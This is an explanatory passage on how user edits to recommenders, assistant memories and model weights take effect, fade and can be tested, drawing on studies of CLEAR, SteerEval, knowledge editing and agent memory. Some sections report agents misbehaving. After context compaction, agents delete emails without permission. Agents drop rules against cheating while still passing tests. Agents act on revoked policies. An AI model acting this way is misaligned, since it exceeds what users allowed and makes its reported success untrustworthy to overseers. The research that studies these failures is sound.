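People who added interests and then watched more than ten videos saw a match that same day for, on average, 79.6% of what they had added. This overstates the edits' effect, since someone who adds "painting" might have received a painting video anyway.

Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with parts of CLEAR switched off. Switching off all the parts that deliver new interests lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 79.6% suggests that around 46% of new interests would have received a matching video without those parts. The estimate is rough because the experiment defined delivery slightly more narrowly.

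| Part of the system | Contribution to same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Searches for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Raised ranking scores | 8.7 points |

The split depends on the order in which the researchers removed the parts, starting with the raised scores and ending with the searches. Reserved positions have little effect if no search has found a video to put in them. When the researchers looked only at the first 16 videos after an edit, each part contributed 12 to 13 points. Either way, a designer who stored the new interest and passed it only to the ranking model would have lost much of the effect, since ranking can't promote a video that nothing retrieved.

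CLEAR handles removed interests differently. It already filtered out groups of videos that belonged to them. In a second randomised experiment, the team added a step that also demoted similar videos among the ordinary recommendations. With this step, removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often after 28 days.

These are relative reductions, and Guo and colleagues do not give the underlying rates. If 40 of every 100 suppressed interests reappeared on the first day without the extra step, about 35 would still reappear with it. That might satisfy someone who is bored with reality TV, but not someone who removed a subject because it distresses them.

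Users' reactions to the added content were mixed. They liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching recommendation and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. The comparison was not randomised, so the kind of video may explain some of these differences. Even so, an operator that values viewing time and a user who values choice could disagree about whether an edit had succeeded.

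For 82.6% of eligible users with an added interest, matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations. That threshold is low enough that the unreadable part of the recommender could still determine most of the feed.

### Profiles that a language model reads

A simpler design keeps the whole profile as prose and has a language model read it to score items. In *SteerEval*, Joyce Zhou and colleagues tested how well such systems respond to edits. They generated each user's profile from 50 movies the user had rated, then added a sentence about one topic, such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies." The model scored 100 movies, half of which fitted the topic, before and after the edit. The 94 topics included 19 genres and 75 content warnings such as "the dog dies".

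The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen movie on the topic ranks above a randomly chosen movie outside it. Asking for more of a topic raised this probability by 0.0476 on average, and asking for less lowered it by 0.0266. With 50 movies outside the topic, this means a movie on the topic moved ahead of about 2.4 of them on average when the user asked for more, and fell behind about 1.3 when the user asked for less.

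Asking for more of a topic worked for 89 of the 94 topics, and asking for less worked for 76. So the edits usually had some effect, but a person browsing the list might not notice it. The table converts the main results into places in the same way.

| Topic | More | Less | More, with the topic stated for each movie | Less, with the topic stated for each movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genres | 5.5 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
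| Content warnings | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |

For the last two columns, Zhou and colleagues added a line to each movie's description saying whether the topic applied. Requests to avoid a content warning then worked about ten times as well. The model could evidently follow the request before but could not tell which movies it concerned, because short descriptions seldom mention that a dog dies. Without the extra line, asking to avoid such movies moved them down by about a twentieth of a place. In a case like this, the developer needs to improve the catalogue, and the user can do little by rewording the profile.

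Some failures came from the wording. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile, instead of adding a sentence at the end, increased the effect of asking for less from 1.3 places to 1.9, possibly because rewriting removes older statements that contradict the request.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a faster ranking method, which turns the profile and each movie's description into vectors and recommends the movies closest to the profile. It responded more strongly than the language model to requests for more of a topic, but when the profile said the user did not want a topic, movies on that topic moved up by 2.4 places. The researchers suspect that any mention of mysteries, favourable or not, brings the profile's vector closer to mystery movies. A user's profile would state her dislike while the system recommended more of what she disliked.

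The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, and a larger one would probably recognise more of the movies. But the averages also leave out 53 content warnings for which the model refused or badly misread the request in over a quarter of its responses. Many of these warnings concerned prejudice, graphic imagery or mental health, which viewers may have strong reasons to avoid.

### A profile that raises every rating

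Text can also affect a system's predictions without giving the user any useful control. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Noah Mamie and Laurin van den Bergh re-examine a recommender that Ramos and colleagues published in 2024, and find an example of this. A language model summarises a person's reviews as a profile, and a second model reads the profile and predicts how that person would rate a movie. Mamie and van den Bergh confirmed that the predictions were about as accurate as those of conventional methods. They then tested the effect of changing the profile.

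In one experiment, researchers replaced a profile of someone who liked romantic comedies with one that named crime and mystery thrillers as the favourite genre. With each profile, the model rated the same 330 movies, 110 from each of three genres.

| Genre | Average rating with the romance profile | Average rating with the crime profile |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | 4.155 |
| Crime | 3.999 | 4.085 |

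Both averages rose, and romance stayed ahead. Crime movies gained slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In effect, the edit made the imagined user rate movies more generously without changing what the user was expected to like.

One can think of each predicted rating as a sum:

rating = user's generosity + movie's general appeal + match between user and movie

The first term is the same for every movie, so changing it can't alter their order. In a test with 25 profiles and 24 movies, the profile accounted for 48.5% of the variation in ratings through this term. The match accounted for 16.1%, or only 4.1% when the model saw movie titles without descriptions. A developer who checked only whether ratings responded to the profile would have concluded that it worked well.

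Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to the training data. Every example paired a person with a movie that person had chosen to watch and review, so the model was never trained on a bad match. It could do well by learning who rates generously and which movies people rate highly. The usual accuracy test has the same weakness, because it only reorders movies the person had already chosen.

For each user, they therefore mixed one movie the user had liked with 99 the user had never rated. On average, the model ranked the liked movie at the 51st percentile, no better than chance. Recommending the most popular movies put it at the 70th, and a conventional recommender trained to rank put it at the 81st.

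Steering the model did not help either. The researchers pushed its activations towards crime until a probe's estimate of the probability that the user was a crime fan rose from 6% to 100%, but crime movies moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. As with the medical hazards that Basu and colleagues studied, the information was present in the activations but had little influence on the output.

The edits covered only one starting profile, so they can't show how often this happens. The explanation suggests training the model to rank movies and including examples that users did not choose. Mamie and van den Bergh recommend this remedy but have not tested it.

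### Adding a text profile to an existing recommender

Many companies already have a recommender and would not want to replace it. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, attached text profiles to seven existing recommenders and tested them on clothes, movies and songs. One model describes each item from its picture, trailer or sound, and a language model combines the descriptions of a user's items into a profile. A text encoder turns the profile into a vector, and training moves this vector close to the one the existing recommender uses for the same user. With some further training, the recommender's scoring method can then work from the text.

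The encoder first learns to predict the genres, colours or other tags of the items each person chose. This links the words in the profile to properties of the items in the catalogue, a link that barely formed in the model Mamie and van den Bergh studied.

Öncel and colleagues tested edits by having a language model add or remove one attribute at a time, then counting how many of the top 20 recommendations had that attribute. Removing a movie genre clearly reduced its share, and adding one increased it, though by very different amounts for different genres. Edits did almost nothing for rare kinds of clothing, such as slippers and swimwear sets. A text box would still accept those words, but it wouldn't show the user that they had less effect than "socks" or "boots".

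The systems also had trouble with dislikes. When the researchers changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", the share of horror movies fell consistently only if the model had trained on profiles that included dislikes. Models trained only on likes did respond when a genre was deleted. Unless a developer has tested negative statements, a button that deletes an entry is safer than an invitation to write "no horror".

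The readable profile also made recommendations less accurate. On the standard ranking measure, the text versions scored between 3% and 32% below the recommenders they were attached to, with the largest losses for songs. A different text encoder raised the scores for songs by 14% on average, so some of the loss came from how the system encoded the profile.

Musical taste may also be hard to put into words. In *Audio Prototypical Network for Controllable Music Recommendation*, Öncel, Penaloza and colleagues (2025) represent it as weights on 80 audio clips that the user can play, each standing for a tag such as "jazz" or "90s". Setting a clip's weight to zero made its tag 34% less prominent in the top 20 recommendations. The same test on another recommender, whose parts were also named after tags, changed the tag's prominence by less than 0.1%.

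### What assistants show of their memory

An assistant's memory holds sentences about the user that the user usually did not ask it to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT data, and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that about 95% of 7,051 updates were automatic.

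Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. Some entries went well beyond simple facts; one described a person's fear of failure in major career decisions. People can't be expected to remember dictating such entries, so they need a place to find and check them.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a memory summary that users can correct by highlighting a passage. A list called Sources may appear under a response to show which memories, chats or files contributed to it. OpenAI says the summary does not include everything ChatGPT can use, and Sources may not show every factor. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version, still available to some users, lists memories separately. The new summary covers more than the list and is easier to read, but users editing it can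 be less sure where a statement came from.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that users can see everything its assistant Claude remembers, arranged by topic, and edit or delete any of it. The help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that a correction applies to every later conversation. Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health unless the user turns that setting on. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, which has a separate switch, so deleting a topic from memory leaves the original conversation searchable.

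In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) compared what five assistants showed on their memory pages with what they could recall. The researchers created accounts for two invented people and mentioned 83 personal details about each during ordinary tasks, without asking the assistants to remember them. The details were unusual, so the assistants were unlikely to answer correctly from general knowledge. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memory, read the memory page and asked about each detail. They later deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

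| Assistant | Extra details found by asking, compared with the memory page | Answers that gave the correct detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3 points | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 30.1 points | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 34.9 points | 23.8% |
| Claude | 0.0 points | 0.6% |
| Replika | 9.6 points | 13.4% |

On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory pages did. The memory pages of Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details, so users could not have found an entry there to correct.

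The audit had a small sample of two invented people with free accounts. The companies also keep changing these features, and the tests took place in June and July 2026, before Anthropic announced its current version. A wait of 48 hours may have been too short, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems and allows up to 30 days to remove what it has derived from past chats. The audit shows what a user could have found by checking two days after deleting a memory, but it doesn't prove that any company keeps deleted memories permanently.

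### Deleted, unmentioned or ignored

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. To remove the information, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it and any other copy. Neither company's assistant automatically removes a saved memory when the user deletes the chat that produced it. Someone who has stopped being vegetarian might delete the saved memory that she is and still receive meatless recipes because of an old chat or a shopping list among her files.

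When an assistant denies remembering something, the information may be gone or the assistant may just be avoiding it, so *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) recommends checking both the answers and the stored memory. In one example, a user gives an update about some bicycles, and the assistant congratulates the user and repeats the total. Deleting only the user's message would leave the number in the assistant's reply, so the researchers removed both. They also had to preserve an unrelated exchange about a tourist office in the same conversation.

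The opposite failure occurs when an entry is present but the assistant doesn't follow it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for how often ChatGPT follows remembered preferences. The rate rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, so ChatGPT still failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of the company's test cases.

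Suppose a user's memory contains "prefers short answers" and she receives a long one. ChatGPT may not have retrieved the entry, since it looks for personal context only when that seems likely to help. It may have retrieved the entry but given more weight to a question that called for detail. Or it may have treated six paragraphs as short. Rewriting the entry as "no more than 100 words" could fix the last problem but probably not the first. The memory page looks the same in all three cases, but a list such as Sources can at least show whether the entry contributed to the response.

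### Notes that agents write for themselves

Retrieval is less of a problem if the text is always in the model's context. A prompt in *AUGUSTUS* (2025) describes a "core memory" that is part of an agent's opening instructions. This memory holds a description of the agent's role and key facts about the user, and the agent can add to it or replace parts of it. Instruction files for coding agents work similarly when the agent loads them at the start of each session. A person can open such a file and change "run all the tests" to "run only the fast tests".

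Core memory has limited space, so most notes have to go elsewhere, where the agent must search for them. The model also may not follow a sentence in its context, especially if another instruction conflicts with it. Anyone who can write to the file can influence the agent, so tampering is a risk.

Agents revise their own notes too, and a revised note can still contain the information it was meant to replace. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a user switches from preferring 60-minute study blocks to preferring 120-minute ones. The agent rewrites its note to say that the user prefers 120-minute blocks, "updated from 60 minutes". The new note is accurate, but a model that reads it later could use the wrong number. The agent eventually deletes the note and writes one that mentions only 120 minutes.

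*Reglos* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, deliberately keeps old versions of stored facts instead of rewriting them. When a user's preference changes, the system marks the old fact as no longer valid, adds the new one and shows the model which is current. Users can inspect, correct and delete entries, and the old versions make it possible to undo these changes and see how a preference developed. If users ask the assistant to forget something, the fact expires and the system keeps the request as a rule. This is less suitable for someone who wants a private fact erased, since expiry only stops the system from using it.

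*A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of twelve open-source AI companions, programs designed for ongoing personal conversation. One writes memories in the first person, choosing them for their emotional tone and importance to the relationship. Another saves diary entries in dated files, and a third scores its memories and can move low-scoring ones to an archive. Users who run such a program themselves can open its memory files and change any line, but the same event might still appear in a summary or an archive.

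They can also edit the instructions that determine what the companion writes down. If its diary covers every argument at length, deleting those entries will not change what the companion records later. The instruction to look for emotional moments is also a sentence in a text file, and rewriting it would affect every later entry.

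## Keeping a change in force while the system learns

A system usually keeps learning after someone edits a word weight, a stored fact or a note. New messages, another round of training or a rewritten set of notes can weaken or remove the edit, even though nobody decided it was wrong. How long the edit lasts depends on how the designer combines it with what the system learns next.

### How an edit fades

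When the user of the mail filter dragged the hockey bar for "ice", its smoothing term rose from 1 to 9 and its likelihood ratio in favour of hockey rose from 2.0 to 5.8. "Ice" accounted for three of the 200 listed words in the hockey folder, so the edit had multiplied the ratio by:

(9 + 3) / (1 + 3) × (10 + 200) / (18 + 200) = 2.9

The first fraction is the boost to "ice", and the second is the small loss from enlarging the hockey folder's total.

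Suppose the user keeps filing messages until each folder holds ten times as much in the same proportions. "Ice" has now occurred 30 times in hockey and ten times in baseball, and both totals are 2,000. If the smoothing term stays at 9, the probabilities are:

- hockey, without the edit: (1 + 30) / (10 + 2,000) = 0.0154
- hockey, with the edit: (9 + 30) / (18 + 2,000) = 0.0193
- baseball, either way: (1 + 10) / (10 + 2,000) = 0.0055

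Dividing by the baseball figure gives a ratio of 2.8 without the edit and 3.5 with it, so the edit now multiplies the ratio by only 1.25. With a hundred times the original data, the edit would multiply the ratio by 1.03. The user's eight imaginary occurrences are still in the model, but they are now added to 30 real ones instead of three.

It is reasonable for the effect of an edit to fade if the edit was a guess meant to be used only until the filter had more messages to learn from, but it is a fault if the user knew something that can't be learned from the messages.

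### Five policies for the same edit

The table shows how five policies affect the "ice" edit after the folders have grown tenfold. The new messages keep the old proportions in the middle column. In the last column, they contradict the edit because "ice" has occurred 30 times in each folder.

| Policy | Ratio if "ice" is still commoner in hockey | Ratio if "ice" is equally common in both |
|---|---|---|
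| No edit | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Treat the edit as extra data | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Hold it in fixed proportion to the data | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Store it as an override | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Penalise the model for departing from it | 2.8 to 5.8 | 1.0 to 5.8 |
| Reapply it after retraining, as "multiply by 2.9" | 8.1 | 2.9 |

Treating the edit as extra data works with any system that learns from examples, and new evidence can eventually correct a mistaken edit. But how long an edit lasts depends on how fast new data arrive. The same edit might last for years for someone who files a few messages but only days for someone who files hundreds.

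The rescaling that Kulesza and colleagues built into EluciDebug keeps an edit in fixed proportion to the word's count. Here the 9 becomes 90 and the hockey probability is (90 + 30) / (180 + 2,000) = 0.055, the same as just after the edit. A mistaken edit also keeps its influence, so the filter still counts "ice" as nearly two to one for hockey even when the word is equally common in both folders. The rule can't handle a word that has not yet occurred in a folder, because a ratio to zero is undefined.

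An override keeps its value whatever the data show. It can survive the replacement of the whole model, and a program can easily list overrides for the user to review, as Meta's CLEAR does with interests. However, the model keeps adjusting everything else, so someone who sets "ice" to neutral may find the same messages still classified as hockey because of "rink" and "skates". An override also stays in force after the reason for it no longer applies.

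To reapply an edit after each retraining, the system must record what the edit meant. "Add eight occurrences", "set the ratio to 5.8" and "multiply the ratio by 2.9" all describe the same change on the day the user makes it. After the folders have grown, the three instructions give ratios of 3.5, 5.8 and 8.1. Dragging a bar doesn't show which one the user meant, so the designer has to choose the meaning that best fits what the screen led the user to expect.

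### Putting the edit into the training objective

A neural network has no single number for "ice" that a designer can hold fixed, but the designer can change what training rewards. In explanatory interactive learning, the system shows its reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects the reasons as well as the answer. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, were particularly interested in predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. The user marks the words or pixels that should not have mattered, and the system trains again with that correction.

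They converted each correction into extra data by copying the example, randomising the marked part and keeping the label. The copies teach the model that the marked part doesn't affect the answer. They compared this with a penalty that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had proposed in 2017. In simplified form, the loss that training tries to minimise is:

loss = prediction error + λ × the sum of (aⱼ × gⱼ)²

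Here gⱼ is how much the model's output changes with a small change in pixel j, and aⱼ is 1 if the user has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Only reliance on marked pixels therefore adds to the loss. The designer sets λ, the strength of the penalty.

Teso and Kersting tested both methods on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the type of clothing during training but was random in the test. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and the penalty raised it to 85%. Using more copies did slightly better than the penalty. The corrections came from a program that marked every misleading pixel without error, so corrections from people would probably improve accuracy less.

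The penalty can also lose influence as unmarked pictures are added. Suppose relying on the patch reduces the prediction error by 0.2 per picture but adds a penalty of 0.4 for each picture a user has marked. With 150 pictures, 100 of them marked, relying on the patch reduces the total error by 30 but adds a penalty of 40, so training moves the network away from the patch. With 1,500 pictures and the same 100 marks, it reduces the error by 300 and still adds a penalty of only 40, so the network goes back to using the patch. Averaging the penalty separately from the error would prevent this, much as EluciDebug's fixed proportion does.

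A penalty also discourages the unwanted behaviour without ruling it out. A large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty, and the user can't tell from the correction whether that has happened. The approach is still popular. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 methods or groups of methods for using such feedback. Ten add a term to the loss, six change the data, and three leave the model alone and adjust its output.

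### Edits that further training removes

Companies often fine-tune a language model, training it further for a particular task. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated material. The edits generally decayed, but by very different amounts. The table shows the success rates for 1,000 edited facts in two cases. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are successors to ROME that can make many edits. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it trains small added tables of numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

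| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning all the weights hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers and training only the others removed more edits than training every layer. A developer therefore has to test the edits after each fine-tuning and reapply any that failed.

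### Thousands of edits to the same weights

Each reapplied edit is another change to the model, and many successive changes can ruin it. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. The models lost the edited facts and became much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, a task unrelated to the edits. When the researchers applied all 10,000 edits together, the model still worked.

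The difference lies in how each method treats earlier edits. If a method ignores them, its corrections can pile up until the weights have grown in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that protect earlier edits can slow this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues' method instead produces the weights that would result from applying every edit so far to the original model at once. It chooses the change Δ to the original weights that minimises:

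λ₁ × error on all the edits so far + λ₂ × disturbance to existing associations

The method keeps a running sum, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem again for each edit. Under the paper's assumptions, the total change to the weights stays below a fixed limit no matter how many edits there are. The result exactly matches that of making all the edits at once only when the edited layers don't affect one another's targets, but the method also worked well in tests where they did.

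In Qwen3-8B, the new method's success rate on one set of facts fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But after 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded questions and kept its original answer on just 8.8% of prompts that the edits should not have affected. Most of this damage had already occurred after 1,000 edits. The method prevents much of the damage that builds up over many edits, but it does not confine each edit to its subject.

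Other recent studies also find deterioration. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports deterioration in earlier methods after 4,000 successive edits. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its weights, and repeated edits gradually distort those directions. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply after only 50 edits in models that handle both images and text. Methods that changed the weights did much better on recent edits than on early ones, which suggests that later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

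An overwritten fact may not be erased. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into a model one after another and found that, after twenty writes, the model answered some of them wrongly even though they were still detectable in its probabilities.

Restricting where edits can go can limit the damage. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only selected entries in a table of short word sequences that the model uses. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The method only works on models with such a table, which most existing models lack.

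### Notes that lose detail when an agent rewrites them

Agents that store what they learn as text avoid damaging their weights, but they can lose information whenever they rewrite that text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task. In one step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without any notes. That rewrite could have erased any correction a person had made to the longer notes.

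Their remedy is to store notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. The agent proposes changes to particular items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so updating one item doesn't change the wording of the others.

Rewriting can also change the meaning of a note without shortening it. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), repeated rewriting shifted the dates of events and turned plans into facts. One woman's plan for an academy became a statement that she "is actively building" it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that such errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites, because each summary is based on the last one, including its mistakes. Keeping the original text lets the agent check its notes against it.

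Zhu, Ro and colleagues tested ten memory systems over 50 sessions in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026). With two GPT models, a memory that repeatedly summarised itself lost 88% and 56% of the facts it should have kept. A system that stored and searched the raw conversations lost none of these facts, but it gave outdated answers for more than half of the facts that had changed. Replacing the model that maintained the notes sometimes caused further losses, even when the new model was stronger overall, so a routine upgrade can remove edits that no user has touched.

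When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process, many agents replace it with a summary. Standing instructions are especially easy to lose in this step, known as compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

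Summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, across several scenarios and summarising methods. Storing the instructions separately and attaching them to each summary raised this to over 90%, which is good evidence for overrides. But when the user repeated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents' test scores often did not reflect the loss, because an agent can finish a task without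 following the rules.

### When edits and evidence disagree

If new behaviour contradicts an old edit, the system needs to know how much contradiction is enough. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give each memory entry a subject and count the later observations that support it (s) or contradict it (f). The entry's score is:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The program retires an entry if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to be retired. A second rule therefore retires an entry when fewer than 34% of recent observations support it, provided there have been at least three. The program keeps retired entries for inspection but no longer uses them.

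In a simulation where the right choices suddenly reversed, this system succeeded 95.0% of the time. A memory that kept every entry active succeeded 21.0% of the time, worse than the 30.9% achieved with no memory. The simulation specified exactly which observations concerned the same subject, which is much harder to determine in ordinary conversation.

These thresholds suit entries the system inferred. They are less suitable for deliberate edits, because a few clicks are weak evidence that someone has changed their mind. For those edits, it is better to use the count to decide when to ask the user. *Talking Back* (2025) describes a system called Frank that queries the user when a new example seems to contradict an earlier, similar one. The user can withdraw or relabel either example. The paper also suggests letting the user explain why both are right, so that the system could learn an exception.

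Two edits can also contradict each other. If they concern the same subject and circumstances, the later one should normally prevail, but in a weighted model their effects may mix. If the user of the mail filter makes an opposing edit by raising the smoothing term for "ice" to 9 in the baseball folder as well, the likelihood ratio becomes (9 + 3) / (9 + 1) = 1.2 rather than returning to its original 2.0, because the imaginary occurrences now outnumber the real ones. An undo button would restore the original ratio.

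A memory system can keep retrieving an old entry after it has been marked invalid, and the agent may then act on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five agent memory systems on a withdrawn policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both policies and always ranked the withdrawn one higher. Agents given these results took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The paper's remedy is to check whether each entry is still valid when the agent reads it.

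After an entry is corrected, conclusions drawn from the old version also need to be updated or removed. If a user corrects "lives in Leeds" to "lives in Lisbon", a note recommending Leeds restaurants may remain. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when someone had corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory. Removing the conclusion too raised this to 99.6%.

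### When to expire an edit and when to ask

An edit can outlast its purpose without any conflict, like the "do not use freeways" setting that an earlier customer left in Fischer's rental car. The right response depends on what the edit was for. These are reasonable defaults:

| Situation | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| The edit has a natural end, such as a trip or a project | Expire it then, and tell the user |
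| A retrained model gives the desired result without the edit | Offer to retire it, after testing similar cases |
| Behaviour repeatedly contradicts a preference | Ask whether to keep it, change it or add an exception |
| A later edit clearly replaces it | Follow the later edit, and keep the old one for undo |
| The two edits may apply to different circumstances | Ask which applies when |
| A different person now uses the system | Ask before applying it |
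| The edit forbids an action or protects someone | Keep it until an authorised person withdraws it |

Lack of use is a poor reason to let an edit expire. A rule against deleting emails without permission may go unused for months because nobody has asked the agent to delete anything, but it will still matter the next time someone does.

Edits that hide things also hide the evidence that could show they are out of date. Someone who removed reality TV from her feed can't show renewed interest by watching it there. The system could occasionally show her such a programme to see how she reacts, but that would override her edit, and could upset her if she had removed the subject because it distressed her. The system could instead ask whether she still wants the edit, without showing her the content, though even this question should be rare and easy to turn off.

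## Testing what a change did

An edit can stay in place for years and still do the wrong thing. Nobody can trace its full effect through a model with billions of weights, so people have to compare the system's behaviour before and after the edit to decide whether to keep it. They first need to test whether the form they are editing affects the system's behaviour at all.

### Checking that the form works

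The simplest test is to remove a displayed entry and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If someone deletes "detroit" from the mail filter's word list, the filter's confidence should change on messages that mention Detroit.

However, removal alone can mislead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested agents that store two kinds of notes: raw records of successful attempts and condensed lessons drawn from experience. They emptied the notes, scrambled or corrupted them, and replaced them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols. These changes usually made the agents much worse at their tasks when applied to the raw records, but usually made little difference when applied to the lessons.

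One of the agent systems had only the condensed lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols barely lowered it. The agent benefited from having text there but hardly used its content. A developer who tested only deletion would have wrongly concluded that people could direct the agent by rewriting the lessons.

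A better test is to change an entry in a way that visibly changes the correct behaviour. If a note tells the agent to sort results by price, the tester can change "price" to "date" and see how the agent sorts them. This also detects effects that don't show up in success rates, since an agent can follow a note without completing more tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that some lessons were too vague to be useful, and that the model already knew enough to do some tasks without them. The tester should therefore choose a case where the entry ought to matter. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the tester needs several runs with each version to separate the entry's effect from ordinary variation.

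### Choosing the cases

Testing an edit requires three sets of cases: the ones it is meant to change, rewordings of them, and cases that should stay the same. It is best to write all three sets before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to drop inconvenient cases.

The third set is the hardest to choose. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of eight methods for making a model forget hazardous biology. Accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and less on more distant ones. Removing knowledge of virology, for example, may harm answers about allergies. A random selection of questions would include few of these closely related topics. But according to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), edits can also disturb facts with no obvious connection to the target, because the model represents them in similar ways. Tests built around the same person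 or place often miss these effects.

The third set should therefore include both close neighbours and a random sample of ordinary requests, with separate results for each. The neighbours are good for finding damage, but they would exaggerate how often it occurs, so the random sample is needed to estimate how many ordinary requests the edit will alter.

### Three scores for language models

Researchers often test editing methods with false facts, because the model is unlikely to give the new answer already. Suppose an edit makes a model place Paris in Italy. Hase and colleagues score such edits using p, the probability that the model gives the new answer, "Italy":

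rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

This is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings and averages the results. The neighbourhood score uses a similar subject whose answer should not change, such as Marseille:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p after − p before| / (0.5 + |p before − 0.5|)

The bottom of the fraction is the largest change possible from the starting probability. A score of 1 means that nothing changed, and 0 means that the probability changed as much as it could. With invented probabilities, the three scores are:

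| Prompt | p before | p after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is located in" | 0.02 | 0.90 | rewrite: 0.88 / 0.98 = 0.90 |
| "Paris is situated in" | 0.02 | 0.60 | paraphrase: 0.58 / 0.98 = 0.59 |
| "Marseille is located in" | 0.02 | 0.12 | neighbourhood: 1 − 0.10 / 0.98 = 0.90 |

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, instead counts how many cases pass a test. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and a neighbour passes if the old answer remains more probable. By this measure, Marseille passes as long as "France" remains more probable than "Italy", even though the edit made "Italy" six times as likely.

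The paper combines the three percentages with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100% on the edited prompts and 96.6% on rewordings, but only 10.3% on neighbours. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 69%, while the harmonic mean is 25.5%.

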